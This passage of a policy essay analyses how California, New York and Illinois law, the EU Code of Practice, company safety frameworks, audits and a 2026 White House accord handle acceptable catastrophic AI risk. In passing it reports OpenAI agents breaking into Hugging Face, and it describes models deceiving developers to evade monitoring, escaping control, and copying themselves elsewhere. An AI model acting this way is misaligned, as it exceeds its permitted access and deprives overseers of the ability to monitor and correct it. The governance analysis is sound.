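The definition that Clymer's group used let a developer disregard an attack if a competitor's model would have given the same help. The state laws partly close this loophole by letting a developer disregard information from its model only if the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model.

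The definition excludes some existential harms. If people gradually lost control of their institutions to AI systems, the loss would not meet the definition, even if it were permanent, if no single incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or destroyed $1 billion of property. Automated AI research, one of the four dangers in Anthropic's company-wide reports, is also not among the three listed kinds of behaviour.

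### One legal class for 51 deaths and for extinction

A severity floor determines which risks a developer must assess. Above the floor, the state laws treat all harms alike. Suppose one developer finds a one-in-10,000 chance that its model will help somebody kill 60 people, and another finds a one-in-10,000 chance that its model will cause human extinction. The first risk is 0.006 expected deaths and the second is 800,000. Each developer must publish a summary of its assessment and may then release its model unless its own framework forbids it.

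The duties in California's law do not increase with the severity of the harm, although legislators wrote in the introductory findings that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A developer may set several tiers of thresholds, with stricter safeguards for worse harms, or a single threshold for every harm that counts as catastrophic. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

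Because the threshold is low, a developer cannot avoid an assessment by dismissing extinction as far-fetched. Model abilities that could help somebody kill 51 people might, if they were stronger, help somebody kill millions, so an assessment of the smaller disaster partly covers the larger one. However, a safeguard that is good enough against the smaller disaster may be far too weak to prevent extinction.

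The probability standard could also exclude the wrong risks. The law sets no numerical threshold for "material". A 1% chance of 51 deaths sounds material and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction may not, although the expected number of deaths is about 16,000 times higher for the second. A court could avoid this result by considering severity when deciding what is material. American courts already do this in securities law, where an unlikely event can be material to investors if its effect would be large enough. Until a court rules, each developer has to interpret the word for itself.

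The floor also limits what officials learn from near misses. California gives a developer 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that follow loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar breach would probably not count unless it involved such deception or caused more than $1 billion in damage.

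### Accepting a risk under the European Code

A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though the Code is voluntary and following it is not conclusive proof. The Code contains the most detailed procedure in any of these laws for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

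The developer first writes a framework explaining how it will decide. For each systemic risk, the framework must normally define *tiers*, which are measurable levels of model capability. The developer can also use estimates of risk or of a model's tendency to misbehave. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must justify the tiers, describe the safeguards each one requires, and estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next tier.

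Before releasing a model, the developer identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It then looks for others and writes scenarios showing how each could cause harm. For every risk, it gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

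Next, the developer compares each risk with its tiers and adds a *safety margin*. The margin has to allow for errors in the tests, safeguards that people might get around, and improvements after the assessment. Suppose the developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 70% on a test of weapons planning, and its new model scores 63%. If users have typically added ten points to earlier models' scores, the developer should treat the new model as having reached the tier. The developer chooses the size of the margin, which the Code requires only to be "appropriate".

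The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, both individually and together. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment, and it may have to restrict or withhold the model in the meantime. These rules apply to development and internal use as well as to release. Considering the risks together improves on the company policies that Ziosi and colleagues studied, which mostly judged each risk separately.

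Finally, the developer sends a *model report* to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. The AI Office normally receives it by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before customers start using the model.

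This procedure resembles the one in Guide 51 but lacks the numerical limits that British regulators publish. Under the Code, the developer chooses the limit, estimates the risk and decides whether the estimate is low enough. The Code calls for scrutiny proportionate to the risk, which goes further than the duties in the American laws. But it does not specify how much more evidence a risk of extinction requires than a risk of 60 deaths.

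The Commission has its main influence after a developer has decided to deploy a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. It can also impose large fines. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

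A recall works best for harms that take time to develop. It could stop criminals from using a model that turned out to be too helpful with cyberattacks, but it could not undo the release of a pathogen and might come too late for a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

### How clearly companies state their limits

Since developers choose their own limits, outsiders need to know what those limits are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion.

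Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

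The last row covers how companies decide what risk is acceptable. Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying each other, but this would help much less with acceptance criteria, because no company sets them well. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the maximum risk it would accept as a probability and a severity. All 12 scored below 25% on this, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

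The scores have several weaknesses. The researchers all did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes better AI risk management, and took their criteria largely from a framework that three of them had helped write. They graded written commitments, so a company with a poor document might still behave carefully, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published new frameworks. But the finding on acceptable risk is consistent with later evidence, since neither Anthropic's 2026 risk reports nor OpenAI's new framework gives a maximum probability of catastrophe.

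Readers cannot easily compare different companies' limits. Stelling and colleagues cite earlier research that criticised unclear thresholds and a lack of harmonisation across the industry. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, while Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. If both companies called a risk "low", they could mean very different things. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing less careful.

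A common format would solve part of the problem. METR (2025) published a template based mainly on the European Code, with example wording and blank sections for each company to complete. But two companies could fill in the same template with limits that differ by a factor of 1,000.

### Whether developers should set the acceptable level

The best argument for letting developers choose is that they know their models best, see new dangers first and can respond faster than a legislature. OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks of the breach at Hugging Face, and a statute written in 2025 would probably not have required the right changes. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, partly because the technology changes quickly. If a legislature fixed a test or a number now, it might soon have to replace it.

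Flexibility also allows a company to weaken its rules. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification, and Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. California requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. This lets outsiders notice a weaker limit, but the state cannot reject a change for being poorly justified.

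The state laws may even discourage precise limits. States can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises to stay below a one-in-a-million risk takes on legal liability it could largely avoid by promising "appropriate" safeguards. Stelling and colleagues write that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" should help a little if its officials enforce it.

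The people exposed to the risk have no vote on how much risk a developer accepts. Customers can stop buying a company's products, but a pandemic or a loss of control would also affect people who never used them. The European Code requires a developer to disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, but not to give them any influence. By contrast, Britain's Parliament debated the chemical plants on Canvey Island, and ministers made the decision.

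Knowing a model well helps its developer estimate the risk, but it doesn't give the developer special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Legislators could separate the two tasks by setting a maximum probability for each level of severity and leaving developers to show how they meet it. Legislators would still have to choose a maximum for extinction, and no developer could currently prove that it met a very strict one. But they would have to defend their choice in public, and voters could remove them for it.

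### Outside audits

Few officials will have the time or expertise to check every assessment. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its Attorney General. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger, but it does not require anyone outside the company to check the developer's work.

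Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Senate's version of the bill, these developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but only on the developer's premises if the developer requires it. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

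The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and examines its internal controls. Neither task requires judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer's framework allows release when senior managers consider the risk low, and the managers sign a statement saying so. The auditor could correctly report that the developer followed its framework, even if the managers' estimate was far too low. The audit would be more useful for finding gaps like Anthropic's missing biological classifiers.

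The European Code comes closer to testing the danger itself, because it requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions. A developer can skip the evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is practical but troubling, because qualified evaluators may be hardest to find for the newest and least understood dangers.

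*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective. Illinois's annual audit is weaker than the audits these experts endorsed because it could come months after a release. METR already reviews some of Anthropic's reports voluntarily, but this depends on Anthropic's continued cooperation.

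### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The framework for these reviews was confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others urged Trump to publish it. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what the government looks for or what result would worry it.

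On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of protection that they promised to adopt:

1. controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
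2. an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
3. an independent outside auditor who assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the other layers and receives the auditor's reports.

The accord covers training as well as release, which matters after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. An auditor under the accord would also check whether the controls work, which is more useful than checking whether the company followed its own procedure. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. None of the four layers sets a limit on how likely or severe harm can be, so each company would still decide what its controls have to achieve.

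The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

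On 3 December, officials met the signatories to set dates for their promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before the standards exist. The companies will also "aim" for their board committees to meet by 31 January to review compliance.

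The auditors must first convince members of the company's own board. This is better than leaving the decision to the team that built the model, because a board committee can question managers and, if it has the authority, delay a release. But its members still owe their positions to a company that profits from deployment. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, contains many of the accord's principles, including independent third-party evaluation. The accord supports turning its steps into law only "over time".
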